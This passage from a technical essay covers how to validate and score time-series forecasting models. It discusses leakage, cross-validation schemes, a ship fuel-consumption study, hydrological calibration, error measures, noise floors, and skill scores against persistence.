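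The wave and swell inputs came from a hindcast, a reconstruction of past weather. Before departure a planner has only a forecast, so the test error doesn't include the error from wrong forecasts. Chittamuru and colleagues did avoid one leak by excluding engine speed and thrust, which already reflect much of the fuel flow.

Treating every step that computes something from data as part of the fitting prevents most of these leaks. The builder should derive the scale factors, outlier limits and list of inputs from the training records only, and recompute them at each forecast origin. Test records should go through the same steps that new records will go through in use, without any filtering on the target that won't be possible then.

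### Which scheme estimates the error best?

Researchers compare schemes by hiding the end of a series and checking how closely each scheme's error estimate matches the model's error there. Cerqueira and colleagues used each scheme to estimate a model's RMSE from the first 70 per cent of a series. They then refitted the model on all of that 70 per cent and measured its RMSE on the remaining 30 per cent. A scheme was better if its estimate was closer to the measured RMSE.

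Earlier studies favoured cross-validation. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, Bergmeir and Benítez (2012) found it more accurate than a single final window for stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time. Ordinary cross-validation caused them no practical problems, but they recommended using contiguous blocks. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Ordinary cross-validation was again more accurate, provided the model was correctly specified.

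That condition explains why shuffling can be harmless here and disastrous on the ship data. Suppose a series follows yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ is independent random noise. An autoregressive model, with yₜ₋₁ as an input, can learn the 0.9, and its error is then just eₜ. The errors in neighbouring rows are unrelated to eₜ, so having those rows in the training set doesn't help. A model without yₜ₋₁ as an input has errors with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. If an input identifies the time, a flexible model can then lower its error by copying neighbouring rows. The ship models had no past fuel values as inputs, so they are of this second kind.

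Ordinary cross-validation is therefore defensible when an autoregressive model includes enough past values and the series is stationary. The builder can check the first condition with the same plot of error autocorrelation used to set the gap. Stationarity is harder to confirm, because a series that has been stable so far may still change next month.

Cerqueira and colleagues objected that the earlier comparisons had set one final window against an average over many folds and had used mostly artificial, stationary series. They therefore compared eleven schemes, including repeated holdout and versions with gaps, on the same three simulated processes and on 62 real series with half-hourly, hourly or daily values. Using a statistical test, they classed half of the real series as stationary and half as non-stationary. The forecasts were one step ahead. Their main model was a set of regression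 rules called Cubist, and they report similar conclusions with lasso and a random forest.

On the simulated series, cross-validation generally beat the single final window, as before. The rest of the ranking depended on the process that generated the series. Rolling origins that moved forward in blocks gave the best estimates for one process and were among the worst for another. On the stationary real series, ordinary shuffled cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second. On the non-stationary real series, repeated holdout and the single final window did best, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst.

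Cross-validation tended to underestimate a model's later error, while schemes that test only on data later than the training data tended to overestimate it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use would normally prefer an overestimate.

Part of the explanation is probably the amount of test data. In a simulated series of 200 values, the scheme has 140 to work with. A final window tests on about 42 of them and cross-validation tests on all 140, so the cross-validation estimate depends less on luck. This helps little if the process changes, because the average then describes a mixture of past conditions rather than future ones. Repeated holdout does well in both cases because it averages over several windows but never trains on data from after the test window.

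### Does the best estimate pick the best model?

A scheme's error estimates can be wrong for every model and still rank the models correctly. If they are all 20 per cent too low, the best model still comes first. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore tested how well schemes choose between models. They used 3,111 real series, most of them daily, and 50 versions of autoregressive models, from linear regression to random forests and small neural networks. For each series, they used the first 70 per cent of the data to pick a model with each of ten schemes, and the last 30 per cent to find which of the 50 was best.

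The schemes picked the best model only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for a random pick, but the median increase in RMSE over the best model was small, ranging from 0.28 to 0.58 per cent. The single final window was the worst scheme. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best ones. However, Cerqueira and colleagues note that it was the worst at estimating the error in the published version of the earlier comparison, which used 174 real series. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, the median increase in RMSE was larger, between about 1.2 and 2.3 per cent.

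These figures suggest that the choice of scheme isn't critical, but they come from a favourable setting. Every model had past values of the target among its inputs, and many of the 50 were versions of the same few algorithms, so a wrong pick was often nearly as good as the right one. Every scheme also led to large losses on some series, which the median doesn't reflect. The models were small, dated from before 2021, and were fitted to one series at a time.

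### The ship study's tuning result

More can go wrong when the candidates differ more, as the ship data show. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned five models under three schemes: five contiguous blocks in turn, their modified expanding window, and three independent blocks, each split 90:10. For each model and scheme they kept the settings with the lowest validation RMSE, refitted the model on the whole training period and scored it once on the last fifth of the record. They did this for three sets of inputs, and the results below are for the set that a voyage planner could use, with speed over ground as the only speed.

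| Scheme used for tuning | Model with the lowest validation RMSE | Its validation RMSE (L/h) | Its final test RMSE (L/h) | XGBoost's final test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous blocks in turn | Lasso | 95 | 70 | −0.004 |
| Expanding window | Lasso | 101 | 72 | 0.688 |
| Independent blocks | XGBoost | 73 | 132 | 0.330 |

Validation on independent blocks would have led to choosing XGBoost, with an expected error of 73 L/h, but its error on the final test was 132 L/h. Either of the other schemes would have led to lasso, whose final test error was about half as large. Ridge regression had the lowest final test error of the five models, 65 L/h, but the highest validation RMSE under independent blocks, 157 L/h.

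The size of the blocks probably accounts for this. A third of the training period is about twelve days of cruising records, so each model trained on about eleven days and predicted roughly the next 29 hours. Tree models do well when the next day resembles one they have already trained on, but the final test covered conditions up to months later. Independent blocks gave a reasonable estimate of how well the models would predict the next day or so at sea, when the builder needed an estimate for the next season.

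XGBoost's results also varied with the tuning scheme. All three rows used the same feature set, training period and test period, and only settings such as the depth and number of trees differed. Chittamuru and colleagues attribute the whole spread, from −0.004 to 0.688, to the tuning scheme.

Their significance tests cast doubt on that. These list how much lower ridge regression's MSE was than XGBoost's for each scheme. Adding those differences to ridge's MSE implies an R² for XGBoost of about 0.45 for contiguous blocks, 0.66 for the expanding window and 0.65 for independent blocks. The same calculation for Random Forest reproduces its reported errors, so the mismatch is specific to XGBoost. Perhaps they refitted XGBoost for the significance tests and got a different model, which can happen because some of its settings make it train on random subsets of the data. In that case, part of the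 spread comes from chance in the fitting. Otherwise, one of the two sets of figures is wrong. XGBoost has its lowest R² on contiguous blocks in both sets, but only one set shows a large difference between the other two schemes.

No scheme was best in every case. XGBoost had its best reported test result, an R² of 0.85, when it was tuned on contiguous blocks and the inputs also included the ship's speed through the water. Random Forest with speed over ground alone had its worst result of the three schemes under the expanding window. For any one set of inputs, ridge regression gave identical results under all three schemes, because the search always selected the strongest penalty available, which barely changes the fit with so many records.

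The penalised linear models were safe under any scheme, but the tree models could gain or lose a lot depending on the scheme. For a planner who will refit the model occasionally and use it for months in between, an expanding window with validation periods as long as the time between refits comes closest to the intended use. If a flexible model wins under one reasonable scheme and loses under another, its lead is too unreliable to justify choosing it over a linear model that does about equally well under both.

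## What does it cost to hold back the newest data?

The most recent records usually resemble the coming months more than any others do, because they show the sensor in its present state and under present conditions. That makes them the best data for both training and testing, but a model tested on them has to be trained without them.

### River models fitted to the whole record

Hydrologists have measured, on a large scale, what is lost by holding back the newest data. Their models compute a river's daily flow from rainfall and temperature. They call fitting a model "calibration", and they usually then check the fitted model on other years, which they call "validation". This is a pass-or-fail check on one fitted model, whereas a validation set in machine learning is used to choose between settings.

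In *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022) tried 50 ways of dividing data from 1980 to 2014 for 463 catchments (areas that drain into one river) across the United States. They used two models, GR4J and HMETS, and treated each as if it had been built in some past year. For a model built in 1990, for instance, they had ten years of data to divide between calibration and validation, and they tested it on later years. Calibrating on older years and validating on newer ones gave worse results in the test period in every analysis. The most robust choice was to calibrate on all the available years and skip validation.

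One alternative is to calibrate on odd years and validate on even ones, so that some recent years go into the fit. *Can hydrologists improve model performance by calibrating their models to discontinuous data?* (2022), a follow-up with HMETS on the same catchments, compared more than 50 such splits with the full record. On average, calibrating on the full record gave significantly better results in 25 per cent of the catchments, and in over half of them when the record was short. The interleaved splits rarely gave better results. Holding data back therefore does reduce performance, but in most catchments with a long record the loss was too small to detect.

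The full record has the advantage of being both longer and newer. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, studied only the effect of length. They took 24 years of data from each of three rivers without a trend in flow and drew eight test years at random, so the test years were scattered through the record and newness played no part. They then calibrated on one to sixteen of the remaining years, and repeated the procedure for 30 draws of test years.

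More calibration years gave better test scores, and using all sixteen beat the median result from using fifteen. The last few years added little, and Arsenault and colleagues concede that a difference of 0.001 in R² (which hydrologists call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency) might be of little practical use. On a river with a longer record, adding the last few of 35 years brought almost no gain. They also found that validation could mislead. A good model scored very poorly on some single years because those years were hard to simulate, and a hydrologist might have rejected it for that reason.

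Both studies used conceptual models, which represent a whole catchment as a few connected stores of water. In the versions that Arsenault and colleagues used, GR4J had 6 adjustable parameters and HMETS had 21. Sixteen years contain about 5,840 daily flows. For a linear regression with 21 inputs and independent errors, the formula given earlier implies that the training MSE would be 5,818/5,862 of the MSE on fresh data, or less than 1 per cent too low. Daily flows are not independent, so the real gap is larger, but models with so few parameters can overfit only a little. Holding back years to detect overfitting therefore brings little benefit.

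The advice to skip validation does not apply to tree models and neural networks, which can have many thousands of parameters as well as settings that someone must choose. In the ship study, XGBoost's reported test results varied widely between tuning schemes. Bierkens (2022), an editor of the journal that published the 463-catchment study, called its evidence convincing but said the conclusion needs testing with other types of model.

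### Random validation sets and later test periods

Neural networks and boosted trees improve step by step during fitting, and builders often stop when the error on the validation set stops falling. When data change over time, builders usually take the validation set from the last stretch before the test period, so the training data end earlier.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) compared ways of dividing the earlier data into training and validation sets, using the eight industrial datasets of the TabReD benchmark and keeping the later test period the same. Choosing the validation records at random improved the test scores of eleven methods by an average of 2.17 per cent over the usual time-based division.

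Choosing the validation set at random leaves most of the newest records for training. The validation error then looks too low, but it is used only to pick settings and a stopping point. This doesn't contradict the case against random splits, because every reported score still comes from a later period.

Cai and Ye tested two explanations on three neural networks. In one experiment, they kept the validation and test sets fixed and reduced what they call training lag by moving the training window closer to the test period. Scores improved by 1.62 per cent on average. In the other, they kept the training and test sets fixed and moved the validation set so that its time gap from the training data was closer to the test set's. This improved scores by 0.59 per cent.

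Cai and Ye propose a split that trains on the newest data, right up to the start of the test period. The validation records come from before the training data, about as far before it as the test period lies after it. The average gain was 2.18 per cent, practically the same as with random validation sets, but the results were steadier. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17 per cent compared with the usual division, against 154 per cent for the random split. A few methods inflate the second figure, but for the median method the rises were still 9 and 75 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Cai and Ye drew three different random splits and included the variation between them. Someone who splits at random does face that variation, though, because they will normally draw only one split.

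Validating on older data assumes that data change over a given span in much the same way backwards as forwards. Cai and Ye found this roughly true where records arrive evenly over time, and less so on two datasets with very uneven sampling. The assumption is doubtful for a sensor that wears out, because the oldest records were made when the electrode was freshest.

The gain from newer training data also varied widely between datasets. In Cai and Ye's scores for each dataset, Russian house prices account for about three quarters of the average gain. Errors on that dataset fell by 5 to 14 per cent, which is plausible in a market where last year's prices go out of date. On the weather data, the closest of the eight datasets to a sensor task, all three networks did 0.6 to 1.2 per cent worse with the later training window. Moving the window forward meant dropping the oldest records, and for temperature,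 losing part of the seasonal cycle may matter more than a few months of lag.

Random validation also seems to become riskier as datasets grow. Cai and Ye's datasets have fewer than half a million rows each. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained on up to about ten million. They kept the training rows the same and took validation rows from either the training period or a later one. With small training sets, the choice made little difference to the error on later data. From around a million rows, neural networks chosen on same-period validation data got better at predicting that period and, on several tasks, worse at predicting the later one. The effect was smaller for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method.

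A late validation set need not be large, however. In a further experiment on three of the datasets, Rubachev and colleagues chose a neural network's settings using either 5,000 or 40,000 late rows, and its results hardly changed. Using only 5,000 would leave most of the newest data for training. But 5,000 rows from a flight-delay dataset describe thousands of flights, while 5,000 readings from a sensor that logs every second cover 83 minutes, so a builder working with sensor data would have to measure the validation set in days or weeks. Rubachev and colleagues acknowledge that how best to divide the newest data between training and choosing settings is still an open question.

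### Three jobs for the same data

Much of the conflict between testing on the newest data and training on it goes away if the builder treats choosing a model, estimating its error and training the final version as separate jobs. For example, a gas sensor might have twelve months of reference data and then have to operate without it for the next three.

| Job | Training data | Data for scoring |
|---|---|---|
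| Choosing settings | Months 1–6 | Months 7–9 |
| Estimating the error | Months 1–9 | Months 10–12 |
| Training the final version | Months 1–12 | None |

The builder can choose settings another way, such as with the split that Cai and Ye propose, as long as that method doesn't use months 10–12. The builder then estimates the error on those months and refits the model with the same settings on all twelve months.

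The usual remedy is to refit the model on all the data after validation and before use. Arsenault and colleagues offer this as a compromise to hydrologists who won't give up validation. Shen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, which extends the 463-catchment study, recommends it for every model. Unlike skipping validation, this approach provides an error figure while still getting the newest data into the model.

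Refitting a model on the merged training and validation data is awkward when validation data determines when training stops. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical datasets, merges the two for the final fit only if a model doesn't use validation data during training. A builder can instead merge them and run the final fit for as many steps as the earlier one, but then there is no check that this number suits the larger dataset.

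The main flaw of refitting is that nobody has tested the model that goes into use. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) distinguishes a "temporary" holdout, where the tested model serves only for evaluation, from a "permanent" one, where it is also the final model. The paper recommends a permanent holdout only when there are plenty of data or when retraining would take too many resources. That advice concerns the amount of training data, but if the sensor drifts, keeping the tested model has another drawback, because its training data are older than a refitted model's would be.

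### What the old score says about the new model

When a builder tests a model and then replaces it with one refitted to all the data, the test score describes the fitting procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a version of this for ordinary linear regression with independent, normally distributed noise. For given input values, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to all the data, and it estimates the average error of models fitted to many such datasets. They find that refitting after a simple train-test split also adds some variation that the usual confidence interval leaves out, but they don't consider this a practical concern.

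Their result assumes that all the data come from one distribution. In that case, the old score tends to be slightly pessimistic, but if the distribution drifts, it can be too optimistic.

Suppose the gas sensor's reading rises by d each month, and the model can only subtract the average excess in its training data. A model fitted on months 1–9 learns an excess of 4.5d. The true excess averages 10.5d over months 10–12, so the model is off by 6d in the test. In months 13–15, when the model is in use, the excess averages 13.5d.

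| Model in use during months 13–15 | Excess it learned | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model, without refitting | 4.5d | 9d |
| Refitted on months 1–12 | 6d | 7.5d |
| Refitted on months 4–12 | 7.5d | 6d |

Refitting on all twelve months is better than keeping the tested model, but the error is still a quarter larger than in the test, because the middle of a twelve-month training period is further in the past than the middle of a nine-month one. The test score carries over exactly only if the builder refits on the newest nine months, which repeats the tested procedure. Real sensors drift less regularly, and a shorter training period may leave out a season, but a test score still applies most directly to a model that is refitted on the same length of data and put to use just as soon after training.

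Rolling-origin scores help because each one comes from a fresh fit on the data available at that moment, as the final model will. In the example, refitting every three months on all the data so far gives misses of 3d, 4.5d and 6d. Continuing the pattern correctly predicts 7.5d for the next period, while the average of the three, 4.5d, would be much too low. It therefore helps to look at the scores in time order before averaging them. If they vary without a trend, their spread gives a rough idea of how far the next refit may differ from the last.

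Even a long run of such scores can't reveal a fault in the final fit. If the reference instrument's inlet was partly blocked in month 12, the refitted model has learned from the bad values, and there is no later test period that could expose the problem. One easy precaution is to run the tested and refitted models side by side on new inputs, which requires no reference values. A large disagreement would be a reason to check the newest training data, though drift could also cause it.

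Some teams also test the final model before anyone relies on it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports results from 18 successive time-based splits for a model built on records of homelessness services, followed by a run in shadow mode, in which the model makes live predictions that no one acts on. Similarly, the gas sensor could stay beside the reference instrument for a few more weeks after the refit. That would delay its move to the street, but the score would then come from the model that will be used there.

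## What does a mean squared error say, and low compared with what?

On the last fifth of the ship record, ridge regression had an MSE of about 4,230. The unit is litres per hour squared, which is not useful to a voyage planner, and the number alone doesn't show whether the model is good. The same MSE would be good for a ship whose fuel flow varies by hundreds of litres an hour but poor for one that burns fuel at a nearly constant rate. To judge it, a reader needs to know the lowest achievable error and the error of a much simpler method on the same records.

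### The usual measures

Let eᵢ be the error on test record i (the prediction minus the measured value yᵢ), and let m be the number of test records. Besides the MSE, the RMSE and R², studies often report the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

MSE = (1/m) Σ eᵢ²

RMSE = √MSE

MAE = (1/m) Σ |eᵢ|

R² = 1 − MSE/σ²

MAPE = (100/m) Σ |eᵢ/yᵢ|

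MASE = MAE/q

σ² is the variance of the measured values in the test window. The scale q is the average absolute difference in the training data between each value and the one before it, or the one a season earlier if the series is seasonal.

Researchers often report the RMSE because it has the same unit as the target, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes. For example, ridge regression's RMSE on the ship is 65 L/h. RMSE and MSE always rank models in the same order on a single window, but their averages over several windows may rank them differently. For example, a model with an RMSE of 6 in each of two windows has an average RMSE of 6 and an average MSE of 36. A model with RMSEs of 1 and 10 has a lower average RMSE, 5.5, but a higher average MSE, 50.5.

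The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and their ratio gives a rough idea of how uneven the misses are. The ratio is 1 if every miss has the same size, and about 1.25 if the misses are normally distributed around zero. It is 1.37 for ridge regression on the ship and 1.47 for XGBoost with the settings chosen on contiguous blocks, so more of XGBoost's squared error comes from a minority of hours with very large misses.

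### Different measures reward different forecasts

Suppose that, given a model's inputs, the measured value is equally likely to be 10, 12, 14, 20 or 44. The model must predict a single number.

| Prediction | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 219 | 8.8 | 29% |
| 14 (the median) | 191 | 8.4 | 31% |
| 20 (the mean) | 155 | 9.6 | 53% |

The best prediction is different for each error measure. The mean gives the lowest squared error. The median gives the lowest absolute error, because raising the prediction by one unit brings it one unit closer to every value above it and one unit further from every value below it, and these effects balance at the median. Percentage error counts a miss more heavily when the measured value is small, so its best prediction is a median with each value weighted by its reciprocal, which is 12 here.

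*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show that the choice of error measure can lead to absurd rankings. Three forecasters predict a very volatile daily value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always gives the true mean, the "optimist" always predicts 5, and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest MSE, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and about one-eighteenth of the statistician's percentage error.

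The statistician could also have had the lowest absolute error, 0.86, by forecasting the median. For percentage error, the best forecast in this simulation is a number just above zero, because it is always wrong by about 100 per cent, while any larger forecast is wrong by many thousands of per cent on days when the true value is tiny. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should name in advance either the error measure or the quantity they want, such as the mean. In three business surveys he lists, published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used percentage error and at most 10 per cent used squared error.

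The choice of error measure can matter when a simple method beats a model. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a chapter on predicting infectious-disease counts, a naive method had lower absolute and percentage errors than the model's one-step forecasts. If the model's forecasts were means, they may have lost partly because the mean does not generally minimize either error. Comparing their squared errors would help to settle that.

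The ship study contains a similar reversal. With settings chosen on contiguous blocks, Random Forest had a final test RMSE of 114 L/h and XGBoost 161 L/h. Yet 65.6 per cent of XGBoost's predictions were within 15 per cent of the measured fuel flow, compared with 62.7 per cent of Random Forest's. XGBoost's RMSE was higher because its remaining predictions had much larger errors.

Chittamuru and colleagues prefer the share of predictions that are off by no more than 15 per cent for planners, because someone deciding on a route can use it directly. For ridge regression, replacing speed over ground with speed through the water, which a ship can measure only while it sails, lowers the RMSE by 5 per cent, from 65 to 62 L/h. The share of predictions outside the 15 per cent margin falls much more, from 17.5 to 10.4 per cent. But in this measure a prediction that is 16 per cent off counts the same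 as one that is 80 per cent off, and a planner who carries a fuel reserve has good reason to care about the difference.

### Three ways to get the same MSE

The MSE also mixes errors that have different causes and different remedies. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

MSE = (μₚ − μ)² + variance of the misses,

where μₚ and μ are the means of the predictions and the measurements. The miss is a difference between two quantities. If their standard deviations are σₚ and σ and their correlation is r, its variance is σₚ² + σ² − 2rσₚσ. Subtracting 2σₚσ from this and adding it back gives

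MSE = (μₚ − μ)² + (σₚ − σ)² + 2σₚσ(1 − r).

The first term is the error from predicting the wrong average, the second from predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third from imperfect correlation between predictions and observations. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) derived this version for river models in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, starting from Murphy's (1988) decomposition of R².

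Each of these three models has an MSE of 9, which gives an R² of 0.91 if the measurements have a standard deviation of 10.

| Model | Error in the mean | Standard deviation of predictions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Damped | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Scattered | 0 | 10 | 0.955 |

The biased model is always 3 litres an hour too high, so its total over 100 hours will be 300 litres too high. The scattered model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 litres an hour, and if they are independent from hour to hour, its total will typically be off by about 30 litres. The damped model's total is nearly right over a typical period, but when the true value is 20 litres an hour above average, it predicts only 14 above.

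The builder can correct the first model by subtracting 3 from its predictions, and the second by stretching its predictions around their mean by a factor of 10/7. The builder should estimate these corrections from validation data, because estimating them from the test window would be leakage. The best such correction for the scattered model shrinks its predictions slightly and lowers the MSE only from 9 to 8.8.

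Gupta and colleagues show that, for a given correlation r and no bias, the MSE is lowest when the standard deviation of the predictions, σₚ, equals rσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. The predictions then vary less than the measurements. With r = 0.8 and σ = 10, predictions with a standard deviation of 8 have an MSE of 36, while predictions with a standard deviation of 10 have an MSE of 40. Minimising the MSE therefore tends to produce a model that underestimates peaks.

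Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the Pitten, an Austrian river. When they regress measured flow on predicted flow, the slope is 0.96, so measured flow is on average close to what the model predicts. When they regress predicted flow on measured flow, the slope is 0.77, so the model tends to underpredict floods. The first slope matters to someone who acts on each forecast as it arrives, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the model would have predicted the last ten floods.

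They also propose another score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (σₚ/σ − 1)² + (μₚ/μ − 1)²).

It is highest when the predictions vary as much as the measurements do. Even then, the second slope is r, which is below 1. The model therefore still underestimates high flows, though by less.

Too little spread in the predictions can also be a sign that a model has simply failed. On the ship's final test period, with both speeds among the inputs, the middle half of the measured fuel flows ran from about 430 to 730 L/h. The middle half of Random Forest's predictions ran from 555 to 770 L/h, so they were too high and too close together. XGBoost predicted hardly anything below 400 L/h, although the measured flow went down to about 230. Ridge regression reproduced the measured distribution closely, which means that the inputs contained enough information to predict the low flows.

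### The noise floor

The reference instrument makes errors too. Write each measured value as y = t + η, where t is the true value and η is a random error with mean zero and variance s². If η is unrelated to both the true value and the prediction p, then

average of (p − y)² = average of (p − t)² + s².

A perfect model would therefore have an MSE of s² on average, which is called the noise floor. If a nitrogen dioxide analyser has a random error of 2 µg/m³, the floor is an MSE of 4, or an RMSE of 2 µg/m³. A model whose true error is 1.5 µg/m³ then has an RMSE of 2.5. Halving the true error to 0.75 lowers the RMSE only to 2.14, so a large improvement in a model looks small near the floor.

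Running two identical analysers side by side gives an estimate of s². If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between their readings is 2s². Any error they share, for instance because they use the same calibration gas, cancels out in the difference, so the estimate does not include it.

An MSE clearly below s² is a reason to look for leakage, but leakage can also occur without pushing the MSE that low. In a random split of a slowly changing quantity with noise that is independent from record to record, a model that copies one neighbouring training record has an MSE of at least 2s², and one that averages k neighbours has at least s²(1 + 1/k). Leakage can bring such a model close to s² but not below it. To get below s², a model needs information about the error in the test reading itself. This happens if the same row is in both the training and test sets, or if somebody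 filled gaps in the reference series by interpolation and then tested on the filled values.

An MSE below s² can also have innocent explanations. An analyser's zero point may drift over several hours, so that its errors aren't independent from one record to the next, and a model that takes the last reading as an input can then predict part of the error. On a short window, the low MSE may also be luck.

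Some researchers remove noise from the test values before scoring, which lowers the measured error without improving the forecast. Take a price that moves every day by an independent random step with variance 1. The forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's has an MSE of 1, and no method can do better. Now replace each test value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The gap between forecast and target becomes (2a + b)/3, where a and b are the next two steps, and the MSE falls to 5/9. The RMSE falls by about a quarter although the forecast is the same. If the builder also smooths the inputs this way, today's smoothed price contains part of tomorrow's, which is leakage.

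Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, found this habit and two others in published work on forecasting the S&P 500 share index. Some studies report only the best of several training runs, and some don't compare their model with persistence, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one observed. According to Sitaula and Opitz, the three habits together can make a forecast no better than persistence appear to cut the error by 30 to 40 per cent.

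### Skill against a simpler forecast

Meteorologists deal with the question "low compared with what?" by using skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on checking weather forecasts, defines it as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually one that takes no skill to make. For squared error,

skill score = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the reference.

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse.

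R² is the skill score against one particular reference, the mean of the test values. This reference is slightly strict, because nobody knows that mean in advance and the training mean would do at least as badly, but it is very lenient when the data have a strong seasonal cycle. If daily temperatures follow a yearly cycle with an amplitude of 10 °C, plus random departures with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the cycle has a variance of 50 and the departures a variance of 9. Predicting the average for the date then gives an R² of 1 − 9/59, or 0.85. Gupta and colleagues warn that R² overestimates skill in this way for rivers that swell with snowmelt every spring, and that comparing it across rivers with different seasonal patterns requires care. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) argue that such values need a suitable baseline to be interpretable.

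For forecasts one step ahead, the obvious reference is persistence. If the series is stationary and the correlation between neighbouring values is ρ, persistence has an MSE of 2σ²(1 − ρ), by the same calculation as for copying a training record, and so an R² of 2ρ − 1. A better reference moves the last value part of the way towards the mean μ, predicting μ + ρ(last value − μ). Its MSE is σ²(1 − ρ²), the lowest of any forecast that is linear in the last value, and its R² is ρ².

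| Correlation between steps | R² of persistence | R² of the best linear forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.04 |

With a correlation of 0.95, persistence has an MSE of 0.10σ². A model with an MSE of 0.08σ² has a high R² of 0.92, but its skill is only 0.20 against persistence and 0.18 against the best linear forecast.

The choice between the two references matters more at lower correlations. If ρ is 0.5, a model with an MSE of 0.80σ² also has a skill of 0.20 against persistence, but it is worse than the linear forecast, whose MSE is 0.75σ². Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that meteorologists had known for more than 30 years that combining the long-term average with persistence beats either one alone, but that this had had little effect on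 how they chose references.

Persistence can be hard to beat. Fofanah (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, used 25 years of national crop statistics from Sierra Leone to predict rice yields in each year from 2018 to 2024. None of the models that used only these statistics beat persistence, which here means repeating last year's yield. A model that used satellite rainfall and temperature data instead had an RMSE of 284 kg per hectare, against 428 for persistence, which is a skill of 0.56. The test covered only seven years, but this model still beat persistence when Fofanah left out the unusual 2018 season.

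The two forecasts become available at different times. Repeating last year's yield needs no data from the current year, so anyone can do it before planting, whereas the climate model uses weather from the growing season of the year it predicts. Fofanah found that rain in May and June was the most important input, so a forecast some months before harvest may be possible.

Persistence can't be used for a gas sensor in the street or for planning before the ship sails, because there is no previous true value to repeat in either case. For the gas sensor, a sensible reference would be its raw reading, or that reading after a straight-line correction.

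### Copying the last frame

A recent example comes from world models, which are neural networks that predict what an agent such as a robot will observe next, given its actions. Most encode each camera image as a list of numbers and predict the next list from earlier ones. Successive images are nearly identical, so copying the last list is already a good prediction. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) found that their own navigation model did worse than copying. The model explained 97.94 per cent of the variance of its target and copying explained 99.62 per cent, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

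Surazhsky and colleagues then tested four publicly released models in simulated environments. Copying had an R² above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, environment and scoring method. All four models beat copying when predicting the encoded images, but two did worse than copying when predicting the agent's own physical state in one environment. One of these had an R² of 0.956, against 0.979 for copying, so its squared error was more than twice as large. The other had an R² of −0.51, against 0.978 for copying. Surazhsky and colleagues say they can't exclude a fault in how their test code handles these two models in that environment.

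They also show a practical advantage of skill scores over R², which can change when the same errors are grouped differently. An untrained network had an R² of 0.54 or −0.57 on the same task, depending only on how they grouped the errors into rows before averaging, because grouping changes the variance that R² divides by. The network's skill score against copying was −28.4 both ways. That score is 1 − A/B, where A and B are the squared errors of the model and of copying, so it doesn't depend on the variance.

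One published comparison of predicted images did not originally include copying the previous frame as a reference. When this was added, all four rival methods on one task did worse than copying on a standard measure of visual difference. The model that the comparison was meant to promote did much better than copying, so its lead stands. The rivals' poor results might be partly due to the software that turns encoded predictions back into images. Of 14 recent papers that report how well a world model predicts, 11 gave no simple reference.

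A skill score against persistence can mislead too. If part of the target changes quickly but predictably, as a counter does, copying the last value does badly and the model gets credit for predicting something trivial. Similarly, in an hourly series with a strong daily cycle, a model that has learned only the time of day may beat persistence where the cycle is steep, so a builder should also compare the model with a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour a day earlier.

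### When the denominator is too small

R², MASE and skill scores are all ratios, and a ratio can become extreme when its denominator is tiny. In another of their in-house tests, Surazhsky and colleagues found a model with an R² of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for copying. The difference is 0.05, but the skill score is −4.45 because it divides by copying's error, which is close to zero.

R² has this problem when conditions hardly vary within the test window. In the ship study, for example, with both speeds among the inputs, XGBoost's lowest validation RMSE under any tuning scheme was 59 L/h, on independent blocks, with an R² of 0.01. On contiguous blocks its RMSE was higher, at 72 L/h, but its R² was 0.75.

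The validation stretches of the independent blocks each cover only about 29 hours of cruising, and fuel flow varies much less over a day or so than over longer periods. The averages over the blocks imply a standard deviation of very roughly 60 L/h, compared with about 144 L/h for the contiguous blocks. An RMSE of 50 L/h would give an R² of 0.31 for the independent blocks and 0.88 for the contiguous blocks.

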